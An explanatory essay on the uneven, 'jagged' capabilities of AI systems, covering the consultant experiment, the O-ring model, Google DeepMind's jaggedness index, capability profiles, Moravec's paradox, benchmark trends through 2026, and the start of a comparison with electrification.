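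There were two kinds of assignment. One was about developing a new product and bringing it to market, and called for ideas, analysis, writing and persuasion. The other was a brand strategy case in which consultants had to reconcile figures in a spreadsheet with subtle clues in interview notes. The researchers chose this second task because it lay beyond what GPT-4 could do well.

The journal *Organization Science* published the study in March 2026 with some revised figures, which Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) summarises. On the product assignment, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks and worked about 25% faster. Human graders rated their work about 32% higher in quality, compared with 40% in the 2023 version. Consultants who had initially scored in the bottom half improved by 31%, and those in the top half by 11%.

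The brand case went the other way.

| Group | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4 and the overview of prompting | 60% | 40% |

GPT-4 handled the numbers correctly but missed the crucial point in the interviews, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion. Most consultants without AI solved the case, so the failure was not due to a lack of ability. Harvard Business School attributes it to over-reliance. The group given the overview did worst, perhaps because the overview made them more confident in the tool, although the figures alone cannot establish the reason.

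The jagged frontier is the boundary between tasks that GPT-4 did well and tasks that it did badly. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a consultant can fall on opposite sides, even within one piece of work. GPT-4's answers are fluent on both sides, so nothing in them shows which side a task is on.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence that GPT-4 caused both the gains and the losses, but it is much weaker evidence about the shape of the frontier. The researchers picked one kind of task on each side, so the results show that a boundary exists and that experienced people can miss it, but not how often ordinary consulting work falls outside it. The boundary they found is also out of date, because GPT-4 was a 2023 model. A consultant who relied on it when using 2026 models would probably miss out on a lot of useful help.

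### Unevenness within a single skill

Writers have since applied "jagged" to other irregularities. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) collects several from earlier research: larger models sometimes do worse than smaller ones on particular benchmarks, extra reasoning can lower a model's accuracy, and performance can collapse as a problem becomes more complex. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes unevenness on a much smaller scale and calls it "local" and "opaque". A model may answer one prompt correctly and give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A change of phrasing or formatting can be enough to cause the error, and users find it hard to predict which changes will.

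A capability profile with one number per skill hides this. Suppose a model scores 80% on questions about tax. Perhaps it has an 80% chance on every question, with a fresh roll of the dice each time. Or perhaps it always gets four-fifths of the questions right and always gets the rest wrong. In the first case, a user who asks three times and takes the majority answer will be right

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.896$$

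of the time. In the second, asking again does not help at all. The benchmark score is the same in both.

### When the weakest skill decides

The blog post *On Jaggedness* (2026) links AI's uneven skills to disagreements about how capable it is. People who judge AI by its best work see rapid progress because that work keeps improving, while people who judge it by its worst work see slow progress because every model so far makes basic mistakes on some tasks.

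Either habit can be right, depending on the job. If researchers can easily check a proof, one correct proof in a hundred attempts is enough. But for a chatbot that talks to millions of people, a single conversation that drives someone into psychosis is a disaster. For jobs between these extremes, *On Jaggedness* uses the O-ring model from economics, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In this model, output is the product of how well each step goes, so one bad step can ruin the whole result.

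In a job with three steps, a person might succeed at each step 90% of the time, while an AI system succeeds at the first two 99% of the time and at the third only 50% of the time.

| Who does the work | Chance that all three steps succeed |
|---|---|
| The person | $0.90 \times 0.90 \times 0.90 = 0.73$ |
| The AI system | $0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.50 = 0.49$ |
| AI for steps 1 and 2, the person for step 3 | $0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.90 = 0.88$ |
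| The person for step 1, AI for steps 2 and 3 | $0.90 \times 0.99 \times 0.50 = 0.45$ |

The AI system is worse than the person on average (83% against 90%) and worse at the whole job, yet with the right division of labour the two together score 15 percentage points higher than the person working alone. With the wrong division, they do worse than either would alone. The consultants with GPT-4 were in roughly this position on the brand case. They could have left the spreadsheet to GPT-4 and read the interviews themselves, but they had to know that this was the right way to divide the work.

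*On Jaggedness* points out that some messy jobs cannot be divided cleanly into steps, so employers can only hand AI whole bundles of tasks. If a bundle includes both tasks AI does very well and tasks it does badly, the gains will be small. This gives employers a reason to redesign such jobs, just as airlines had a reason to want runways.

For the same reason, it is risky to wait for a system's worst skill to catch up. By the time a very uneven system matches people at what it does worst, it will be far better than them at nearly everything else. Judging by the worst case is usually cautious, but here it would delay recognition of how capable the system has become.

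### Google DeepMind's jaggedness index

None of these descriptions gives a number for how uneven a system is. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a Google DeepMind paper by Morris, Altman and colleagues, proposed one in January 2026. They think it could be useful in safety, where a model that is very persuasive but often wrong poses a different risk from one that is good at hacking and easily talked out of its safeguards. It might also help users, who tend to trust a model on everything after seeing it do something brilliant.

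Before measuring an AI system's skills, someone has to choose which skills to measure. Morris and colleagues describe three kinds of list. The first uses the broad abilities that psychologists distinguish, such as memory and reasoning. It has a manageable ten to twenty categories, but good scores on them may not carry over to practical work, and the list may leave out skills that people do not have. The second uses practical skills such as coding and writing, which are easier to interpret but almost endless (a European Union database has about 14,000). The third uses the tasks people already use AI for, so it always lags behind new developments.

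The next step is to put every skill on a common scale. A mathematics contest marked out of 15 and a set of puzzles marked in percentages cannot be compared directly, so the method measures both in terms of how people do. For task $i$, let $x_i$ be the model's score, $\mu_i$ the average human score and $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation, which describes how widely people's scores spread around that average. The z-score is the model's distance from the human average in standard deviations, and the method then clips it at a limit $C$, for example 3:

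$$z'_i = \max\!\left(-C,\ \min\!\left(C,\ \frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right).$$

Clipping keeps one very large score from outweighing the rest. If people can hardly do a task, a model's raw z-score might be in the hundreds. A limit of 3 is somewhat arbitrary, and Morris and colleagues suggest basing the limit on a level of human performance, such as 2.3 for the best person in a hundred or 3.1 for the best in a thousand.

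The jaggedness index $J$ is the standard deviation of the $N$ clipped scores around their own average $\bar z'$:

$$J = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(z'_i-\bar z'\right)^2}.$$

It runs from 0, when the model is equally far above or below people at everything, to $C$, when half its scores are at the top limit and half at the bottom.

The paper's example uses two Gemini models and two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics contest for students who did well in an earlier round. ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles in which the solver must find the rule that changes one coloured grid into another.

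| Model and test | Human average | Human standard deviation | Model's score | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 1.99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | −1.02 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, mathematics | 6.24 | 3.5 | 14.25 | 2.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, visual puzzles | 64.2% | 22.8% | 75% | 0.47 |

With only two tasks, $J$ is simply half the distance between the two z-scores:

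$$J_{2.5} = \frac{1.99-(-1.02)}{2} \approx 1.50, \qquad J_{3} = \frac{2.29-0.47}{2} = 0.91 .$$

The average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38 while $J$ fell by about 0.6. Morris and colleagues interpret this as Gemini becoming more capable and smoother, since it improved more on the puzzles than on mathematics. They use the example to illustrate the method and do not endorse the two tests.

### What the index can miss

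Two tests are too few to support any general claim about Gemini, and $J$ also depends on which tests are chosen. Suppose someone added three more mathematics contests and Gemini 2.5 Pro did about as well on each. Its scores would be roughly 2, 2, 2, 2 and −1, and $J$ would drop from 1.5 to 1.2, even though the model's strengths and weaknesses had not changed.

The tests can also run out of room. Nobody can score more than 100% on the puzzles or 15 in the contest, so the highest possible z-scores are

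$$\frac{100-64.2}{22.8} \approx 1.57 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{15-6.24}{3.5} \approx 2.50 .$$

A model that made no mistakes on either test would still have a $J$ of about 0.47, although it would have no weakness that these tests could detect. The remaining jaggedness comes from the human scores, because the average person is closer to the top of the puzzle test, in standard deviations, than the average contestant is to the top of the mathematics test.

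Some scores are now close to the maximum. The ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reports that the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, a z-score of about 1.46. The same ceiling affects the comparison between the two Geminis. Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.30 on mathematics and 1.49 on the puzzles, but it could have gained at most 0.51 on mathematics. Some of the smoothing may therefore mean only that the contest had become too easy to show further progress. Converting these scores to percentiles is also risky, because a normal curve with this average and spread would place about 6% of people above 100% on the puzzles.

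On harder tests, however, clipping can hide large differences between skills. Suppose a model has raw z-scores of 4, 10 and 40 on three skills. With $C = 3$, all three scores become 3 and $J$ is zero, so the model counts as perfectly smooth even though one skill is ten times as far above human performance as another. Morris and colleagues hope that changes in the index will give early warning of dangerous spikes, but the index would not change if a model's hacking skill rose from 4 standard deviations above human experts to 40. Publishing the raw scores beside the clipped ones would reveal the rise, but would mean giving up the single number.

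They also mention measures based on the median absolute deviation, the typical distance from the middle value, which limits the effect of extreme scores without a cut-off. But when used to measure the spread between skills, it can fail to reflect the kind of weakness people worry about. For scores of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −3, the middle value is 2 and the typical distance from it is zero, while the standard deviation is 2.

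The index leaves out the overall level of skill by design. A program that was hopeless at everything would score −3 on every skill, but its $J$ would be zero, the same as for a program that was superb at everything. The index therefore makes sense only alongside the average score, and preferably also the lowest score, which Morris and colleagues regard as the better guide to how close a system is to AGI.

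### Is the machine jagged, or the yardstick?

Moravec pictured machines as level water and people as jagged land, because he thought that computers' potential extends evenly over all tasks, whereas people are strong only where survival once required it. The DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues reverses this picture. Its method subtracts the human average from every score, so the average person becomes a flat line and the model's scores form the peaks and valleys.

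The DeepMind paper calls jaggedness "an inherently anthropocentric concept". People have uneven skills too, but a model that was good and bad at the same things as people would count as smooth. Jaggedness in this sense is a relation between two skill profiles, so people would count as very jagged if they were compared with a calculator.

The result therefore also depends on which people set the baseline. In the worked example, the mathematics baseline comes from contestants and the puzzle baseline from ordinary people. If ordinary adults had taken the contest, they might have averaged 1 question out of 15, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With the same answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro would then have a mathematics z-score of about 8, clipped to 3, and a $J$ of 2.01 instead of 1.50.

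A model's z-score also depends on how much people differ from one another. Nearly every adult can count the chairs in a photograph. If the human average were 99% with a standard deviation of 1, a model that scored 95% would be four standard deviations below average and would hit the lower limit. On a test where people varied widely, the same four-point gap would produce a much smaller z-score. A large z-score helps someone decide whom to trust with the counting, because it marks a mistake that people almost never make, but it is less useful for judging how much harm the mistake will do.

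Still, the comparison with human ability explains only part of the unevenness. People decide which tasks to give a machine by how hard the tasks seem to them, and the consultants got wrong answers because that was a poor guide to what the model could do. A model that changes its answer when someone rewords a question is also uneven compared with itself, regardless of how people would score.

### Profiles measured against what tasks demand

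A profile can be built without a human average. *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, August 2026) builds one from the demands of each test question, and explains the idea with a high jumper. Someone who has cleared 85% of her jumps may be an athlete or may have set the bar low. But if we know she can clear anything up to two metres and nothing much above it, we can predict that she will fail at three metres.

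To measure task difficulty, the researchers had two language models rate 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Each rating, from 0 to 5, showed how much of an ability, such as planning or working memory, the question required. The researchers started with 18 abilities, dropped two on which the raters did not agree, and merged the rest into eight because hard questions tend to need several abilities at once. They then estimated the abilities of six Google and OpenAI models based on which questions each had answered correctly.

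For each ability $k$, the margin is the model's estimated capability minus the demand of the question, $m_k = c_k - D_k$. The margins combine in a way that gives extra influence to the lowest. Leaving aside a constant, a model with margins of 3 and −1 on a question that needs two abilities gets

$$-\ln\!\left(\frac{e^{-3}+e^{1}}{2}\right) \approx -0.33,$$

which corresponds to a 42% chance of success. A plain average of the two margins would give 73%. Prunty and colleagues chose this rule because it worked well at recovering the abilities of 20 simulated systems whose true profiles they knew. They had not yet shown that abilities combine in this way on real tasks.

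| Ability | Average estimate for the six models | Correct answers on questions that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory (general knowledge) | 5.59 | 59.0% |
| Social cognition | 4.08 | 65.2% |
| Language | 4.02 | 58.8% |
| Integrating and controlling information | 3.70 | 58.8% |
| Episodic memory (particular events) | 3.23 | 56.0% |
| Planning and simulating actions | 1.99 | 57.3% |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.22 | 56.8% |
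| Object permanence (things persist when out of sight) | 0.29 | 45.8% |

All six models had similarly shaped profiles, with scores varying far more across abilities than across models. Of the abilities related to Moravec's peaks, social cognition is near the top of the table, while the understanding of objects, which is closer to hand-eye coordination, is at the bottom.

The estimates need careful reading because the last column varies much less than the one before it. Semantic memory and instrumental reasoning differ by only 2.2 percentage points in correct answers, on almost the same set of questions, yet their estimates are more than four points apart. Nearly all of that gap comes from how the statistical model attributed each failure to an ability. The three lowest estimates are also for the abilities that were hardest to separate from others in the model.

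The rating scales still use people as a reference. The researchers intended most adults to reach level 1 and only a small minority to reach level 5. They do not claim that level 4 in one ability is as demanding as level 4 in another. If the scale for object permanence were stricter than the rest, all six models would look weak at it. The shape their results share could therefore come partly from the scales.

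Comparing models on a single ability is safer, because every model answers the same questions, with the same ratings. On planning, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 and the next best model scored 2.37. Researchers would have to give people the same questions to learn whether the overall shape of the scores is peculiar to machines. Prunty and colleagues proposed this comparison but had not done it.

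They did ask people about their jobs. In a survey, 410 employees chose the five most important activities in their work and divided 100 points among the abilities that each one needed. These weights $w_k$ combine with a model's capabilities $\theta_k = e^{c_k}$ in a suitability score,

$$S = \left(\sum_k w_k\,\theta_k^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $p$ sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. Take two equally important abilities at 8 and 2. With $p = 1$ the score is their ordinary average, 5. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes 4, the square root of their product, and for very large negative values of $p$ it falls to 2, the weaker of the two. Armer's weights are back, with the O-ring problem added.

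The researchers used $p = 0$, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked first for all 18 activities in the survey. This ranking doesn't estimate how likely any model is to do the work properly, because the employees rated how important each ability was, not how much of it the job required. The tests were also mostly text, and the models took them without outside tools. In a working system, a separate program that tracks what is happening in the background could make up for poor object permanence, making the model suitable for jobs that its own profile seems to rule out.

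## Why AI skills are uneven, and whether the gaps are closing

Prunty and colleagues found similar profiles in Google and OpenAI models. If the similarity is not just a product of the rating scales, it probably comes from methods and materials that both companies use.

### Moravec's paradox

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, ten years before he described the flooded landscape, Hans Moravec observed that engineers could fairly easily make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's ability to see and move was difficult or impossible. People now call this Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution built the machinery for sensing and moving into large parts of the brain over as much as a billion years, so people use it without noticing any effort. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people are still clumsy at it.

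The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan disputes both the observation and the explanation in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, a January 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology. He says nobody has tested the paradox on a fair sample of tasks. Some tasks, such as tic-tac-toe, are easy for both people and machines, and others, such as predicting stock prices, are hard for both. Researchers rarely discuss either kind. Suppose 100 tasks were split evenly among the four combinations of easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines. How hard a task was for people would be unrelated to how hard it was for machines. But anyone who ignored the 50 tasks that were easy for both or hard for both would find that every remaining task was easy for one and hard for the other.

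Narayanan also points out that computer vision used to be a standard example of the paradox. Around 2012, deep learning on graphics processors transformed object recognition, and people stopped citing vision as an example. The main scientific ideas behind this advance already existed when Moravec published his book, so knowing how long ago eyesight evolved did not help predict when machines would acquire it.

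This is a good argument against using the paradox to make predictions, but the reversal is real for some tasks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that robots have a success rate of 12% on real household tasks, compared with 89.4% on a benchmark of simulated handling tasks. The gap suggests that robots have less trouble with movement itself than with homes, which vary in ways a simulator does not.

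### What the training data cover

GPT-3 was trained mostly on internet text, which people did not write to teach a balanced set of skills. That text contained many conversations but few long multiplications, so GPT-3 was better at conversation than at long multiplication.

Clocks are a good example, since watches in advertisements almost always show 10:10. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, asked 52 image generators for pictures of three clocks. When the request mentioned no time, 67% of the images showed all three at 10:10. When asked in digits for 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, the 20 current models drew all three clocks correctly in only 34% of images. Describing the position of the hands in words did no better, at 30%. Adding a drawn dial to copy raised the figure to 75%.

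So the models can usually draw hands at other angles. What they lack is a reliable route from the words to the angles, which is what one would expect if nearly every clock in their training photographs showed the same time. (Only a look at those photographs could confirm it.)

More data does not always help. Stanford HAI describes an experiment in which Fu and colleagues gave models extra training on 5,000 artificial pictures of clocks. The models got better at reading clocks in familiar styles, but not clocks in real photographs or clocks with distorted dials or thinner hands. When a model confused the hour hand with the minute hand, it also became worse at judging where the hands pointed. Stanford HAI concludes that the difficulty has less to do with training data than with combining several visual cues.

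A child who has learned to read one kitchen clock can read most others. *Jagged Intelligence* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who argued that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people". If he is right, poor generalisation makes thin data more harmful, because a learner who generalises well can reason across the gaps.

### Skills that a program can mark

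After the first stage of training, developers improve many models by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem many times, a scoring system rates the attempts, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If a model solves a hard mathematics problem once in 100 tries, a program that checks answers will find about 100 good attempts among 10,000, and the model can learn from those. If the problem is a business strategy, 10,000 attempts may contain just as many good ones, but nobody can identify them until years later.

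In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner of CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says AI has advanced so fast in mathematics and programming partly because answers can be marked automatically. Her example of a task that is hard to mark automatically is planning children's summer holidays, with camps of different lengths, mixed reviews, and friends going to only some of the camps. The task is not intellectually taxing, but a developer would struggle to write a program that scores the plan. Narayanan makes a similar point about law, where no one can give a machine instant, accurate verdicts on millions of arguments.

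The evidence fits this explanation. Models now solve nearly all of Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems, but they do much worse on office projects that run for weeks and involve thousands of emails, transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that in June 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, met every requirement on just 3% of 91 such tasks. The standard is severe, since missing one requirement fails the whole task. The projects are also long and their evidence is scattered among many files, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference comes from the lack of automatic marking.

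The range of markable skills can also grow. Proofs became much easier to mark once mathematicians could write them in Lean, and developers have strong reasons to look for similar tools in other fields.

### Whether one skill costs another

A developer who spends more effort on mathematics may have less to spend on planning. Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, turn this into a theory. Let $C_i$ measure a model's performance on skill $i$, and let $g$ be the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that raises the training error fastest. Training moves the weights the opposite way. The share of a training step that falls on skill $i$ is

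$$E_i = \frac{|\nabla C_i \cdot g|}{\sum_j |\nabla C_j \cdot g|}.$$

The shares add up to 1. If mathematics takes 80% and planning 20%, raising mathematics to 90% halves what is left for planning.

Shu and Wei allow an exception for skills that depend on the same structure inside the network. They measure this shared dependence by the cosine of the angle between the directions that improve each skill. If coding and planning respond equally strongly to changes in the weights, a step that raises coding by one unit raises planning by half a unit at a cosine of 0.5 and lowers it by half a unit at −0.5.

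The theory is weaker than the word "budget" suggests. The shares add up to 1 because Shu and Wei define them that way, so the sum alone cannot show that any skill has suffered. They prove that when one skill takes more of a fixed budget, the gain they can guarantee for the others falls, but the actual gain may not. Developers can also enlarge the budget by training for longer. Learning to predict text improved many skills together, and such shared gains may matter more than the trade-offs between skills. Shu and Wei do offer testable predictions, for instance that uneven shares early in training should predict uneven skills later, and predict them better than model size does.

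### Learning only part of a step

Tsiokos (2026), in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?*, built a small game in which every correct answer is known, to see how a network can be good on average and still fail in particular places. In each round, four records place weights in five slots. Only the total in slot 1 matters. A total of 12 or less counts as low, 24 or more as high, and anything between as neutral. A high round turns a hidden switch on, a low round turns it off, and a neutral round leaves it alone. The switch sets the odds for the next round:

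| Switch | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| On | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

The network was given only the records and trained to predict these odds, without being taught to add up the slots. Tsiokos used a simple statistical model to recover the totals from the network's internal activity. Training made the slot 1 total easier to recover, raising the model's accuracy on new boards from 26–37% to 97–98%. It also made the totals for the other four slots, which the task never needs, harder to recover, and accuracy on those fell from 24–37% to 5–10%.

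The network's average error was tiny, far below that of a predictor that knew the current board perfectly but ignored earlier ones. But on some specially constructed sequences, its odds were wrong by about 0.25, the full difference between the switch being on and off. Tsiokos checked all 24,435 possible boards on a later set of three networks and found 473 misreadings in total. In 433 of these, the slot 1 total was within one unit of a boundary between categories.

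In another experiment, Tsiokos took a network that computed the totals perfectly and trained it further on the prediction alone. After a single update, it got 393, 5 and 518 of 1,555 test cases right in three runs. With steps a tenth of the size, it got 1,554, 1,468 and 1,553 right. Much of the damage therefore depended on the size of the training step, which weakens the experiment as evidence that training one skill damages another.

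These networks had about 40,000 weights, and Tsiokos tested one family of games with three runs per condition. It is not yet known whether LLMs have half-learned steps of this kind. But the experiment does show that errors can cluster around a boundary inside the task that nobody would notice from the average score.

### When users cannot see the holes

The economist Joshua Gans is less concerned with where errors come from than with what they do to the user. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* he lays tasks out along a line. The AI system knows the right answer at scattered points and guesses in between by drawing a straight line from one known answer to the next. The true answer wanders at random between them, so for a task $x$ between known points $a$ and $b$ the expected squared error is

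$$\sigma^2(x)=\frac{(x-a)(b-x)}{b-a}.$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, so AI is more reliable where the points are close together than where they are far apart.

Gans compares this to a bridge whose spans alternate between 2 and 8 metres, with the longer ones more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the distance on long spans, so the average span underfoot is

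$$0.2\times 2 + 0.8\times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}.$$

With equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans, the simple average is 5 metres, but the average a walker experiences, weighted by distance, is 6.8. A walker who accepts an average of at most 6 metres would therefore be right to stay off. Halving every span lowers the experienced average to 3.4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer spans. Gans concludes that larger models likewise become more reliable without becoming more even.

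His conclusion depends on engineers adding the new supports all along the bridge. Halving the spans takes two extra supports for every 10 metres. If engineers put both in the 8-metre span instead, the spans become 2, 2.7, 2.7 and 2.7 metres, and the experienced average drops to about 2.5. Developers can also target the weaknesses of AI systems, but only if they know where they are.

Users benefit from the same knowledge. Imagine two systems that each answer 90 of a law firm's 100 questions correctly. A correct answer saves £10 of work, and a wrong one costs £120 to put right. One system fails only on old leases, and the staff know it. They use it for everything else and save £900. The other makes ten errors with no visible pattern. If the staff trust it throughout, the result is

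$$90\times £10 - 10\times £120 = -£300,$$

so they are better off without it, even though it is exactly as accurate.

If the second system had a warning light that caught eight of the ten errors but also came on for 15 correct answers, it would save the staff £510 if they ignored every flagged answer. If the developer instead raised its accuracy to 97%, the system would be worth £610 with no warning light. Knowing exactly where the last three errors were would then add only £360. Gans likewise concludes that, in general, warnings matter most while a system is not yet good enough to use blindly. He also finds that users are slow to learn where a system makes errors when tasks differ in many ways, and a new version of the model may force them to start again.

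### Bottlenecks and reverse salients

In One Useful Thing's *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick, a co-author of the consultant experiment, borrows from work on technology the idea of a bottleneck, the part of a process that limits the whole. In his example, researchers used GPT-4.1 to repeat and update 12 Cochrane reviews, which are careful summaries of medical evidence. The model and its supporting software screened more than 146,000 citations and did about 12 work-years of reviewing in two days. But they could not open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data, so a person had to handle those cases. Some bottlenecks don't depend on AI's skill, since a clinical trial still takes time to recruit patients and run, however quickly AI finds promising drugs.

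The historian Thomas Hughes noticed in the growth of electrical networks that one lagging part can hold back an entire system, and he called that part a "reverse salient." On a military map, a salient is a stretch of the front line that bulges forward, and a reverse salient is one that has fallen behind. Engineers concentrate on the lagging part because much of the system's progress depends on fixing it.

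Mollick thinks image generation was a reverse salient for AI. Models could already summarise a book and plan a presentation, but they had to build the slides by writing code, and the results were dull. In late 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, an image generator that could draw legible text and coherent scenes. Google's NotebookLM could then draw each slide as a picture, in almost any style.

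Improving one skill can make a model useful for several tasks at once. As a rough example, suppose slides, posters and diagrams each require three skills that a model gets right 95% of the time, plus legible drawing, which it gets right 20% of the time.

| Change | Chance of success for each product |
|---|---|
| None | $0.95^3 \times 0.20 \approx 0.17$ |
| Perfect one of the three strong skills | $0.95^2 \times 0.20 \approx 0.18$ |
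| Raise drawing to 95% | $0.95^4 \approx 0.81$ |

One improvement in drawing makes all three products practical, while years of work on the strong skills would hardly help. Second Thoughts' *The Future Is Already Here, It's Just Not Evenly Distributed* adds that people adopt AI for a task when it becomes good enough, and that the last improvement needed may be small. Use can therefore rise sharply after a modest technical gain.

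Mollick advises people to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks. The advice is sensible but easier to follow in hindsight, since removing one bottleneck may expose another. For example, the new slides were pictures, so users could not edit them. A weakness that isn't a bottleneck may also last a long time because nobody has much reason to fix it.

### Old gaps close and testers find new ones

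Some large gaps have shrunk quickly. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles without instructions, so the solver has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. People can solve all of them. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that the best frontier model scored 0.50% at launch. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, and in September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

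Those scores come from the foundation's standard harness, the software that presents the puzzle to a model and passes on its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) also reports 99.9% for the same model on a harness with OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. The foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison between models. The 37-percentage-point difference still matters for judging what AI can do, because better software around a model can remove much of what looks like a weakness in the model itself.

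Clock reading has improved too. ClockBench tests models on 180 clock-face designs. At its launch in September 2025, every model failed to read the same 61.7% of the clocks, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*.

| Date | Best model on ClockBench | People |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 13.3% | 89.1% |
| March 2026 | 50.6% | 90.1% |
| September 2026 | 66.7% | about the same |

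The March figures are from Stanford HAI, whose report uses clocks to illustrate jagged intelligence. The latest score is from Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026). The gap between models and people shrank from 76 points to about 23 in one year. Stanford HAI also found that when people misread a clock, they were typically off by three minutes, while models were off by one to three hours.

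Other visual gaps remain wide. Understanding AI's *Anthropic has caught up to OpenAI in image understanding* (June 2026) found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 could solve many picture problems that the previous year's models had failed, but still reasoned about geometry at the level of young children. In October, Scale Labs and the start-up Elorian introduced Humanity's Sixth Sense, a set of 522 questions about scenes and video clips, such as whether a car will fit through a gap or who in a room holds unspoken authority. The Russian press report *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026) lists scores of 53.6% for GPT-6 Astra and 93.1% for people. It attributes 94% of the errors to things the models failed to see and 5% to faulty logic. Letting the models reason for longer did not help.

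More effort doesn't guarantee better results with scientific pictures either. In Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (November 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per question as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored nearly the same. The best model answered 64% of the questions correctly on all three attempts.

These tests don't show that gaps appear as fast as they close, because testers look for tasks that people find easy and models get wrong. Narayanan found the same selection behind Moravec's paradox. Testers will have new failures to report as long as any remain. Rising scores, however, can overstate progress, because developers can train for a test once they know about it. A fairer measure would sample tasks without regard to how models do on them and then follow that sample for years.

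### Will the unevenness last?

In her talk, Toner describes the view that the gaps will close, then argues against it. Some people expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a person working from home can do. Others expect AI to automate AI research and then fix its own remaining weaknesses. She considers a chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner the clearest example. It places GPT-2 at the level of a preschooler and GPT-4 at that of a smart high-school student, then extends the line to an automated AI researcher. Like Moravec's rising water, the chart shows AI ability as a single level. Tomas Pueyo, whose argument Mollick describes, accepts that some AI skills will lag. But he expects even those to surpass people's, because human ability hardly changes while AI's grows rapidly.

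Toner expects large gaps to persist, and automatic marking is only part of her case. Much work depends on context that nobody can paste into a model. A colleague of hers who manages research grants has to use several awkward university websites, work from guidance that is sometimes out of date, and know whom to phone when something goes wrong. Some AI systems also have to deal with opponents. A military system faces an enemy who is trying to fool it, whereas a scientist's AI assistant works among people who want it to succeed. Other work seems mental but depends on physical experience, such as when a chemist gives advice based on 40 years of building and mending equipment.

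Mollick also points to LLMs' lack of lasting memory, which Karpathy complained about. If this proves harder to fix than companies expect, LLMs could become superhuman at many things without ever being able to do a whole human job.

Toner and Pueyo disagree less than they seem to. Toner accepts that AI may eventually surpass people at most or all things, and she expects a good deal of disruption before then. She objects to ignoring the years in between. If AI overtakes programmers a decade before it overtakes grant administrators, Pueyo will have been right about the outcome, but for ten years employers will have needed grant administrators much more than programmers.

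Progress on clocks and puzzles since Toner's talk supports Pueyo's view. But a program can mark both, so Toner would also have expected rapid gains on them. There is much less evidence of catching up where feedback is slow or expensive, and some skills are still far behind. Household robots, for example, have a success rate of 12%. Automated AI research might speed up progress on these skills, but it would not remove the wait for results. An automated researcher could rewrite a training program overnight and still need years to find out whether a business strategy had worked.

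## Electricity, steam and horses: how fast the effects arrive

People who compare AI with electricity care less about what AI can do than about how fast people put it to use, and how long a working machine takes to change what an economy produces. In American factories, electricity took about forty years to do this.

The economic historian Paul David made the comparison famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Three years earlier, the economist Robert Solow had joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. David answered that an observer in 1900 could have said the same about dynamos, the machines that generate electric current.

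### One large motor, then many small ones

In a nineteenth-century factory, a single steam engine or water wheel turned metal shafts that ran the length of each floor's ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that the whole system turned all day, even if most of the machines were idle, and that one broken shaft could stop an entire room. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

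Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electric motors in 1883. They replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. In textile mills, one large motor might drive more than a thousand looms. In the 1890s, some factories moved to "group drive", in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. "Unit drive", with a separate motor for every machine, became common much later.

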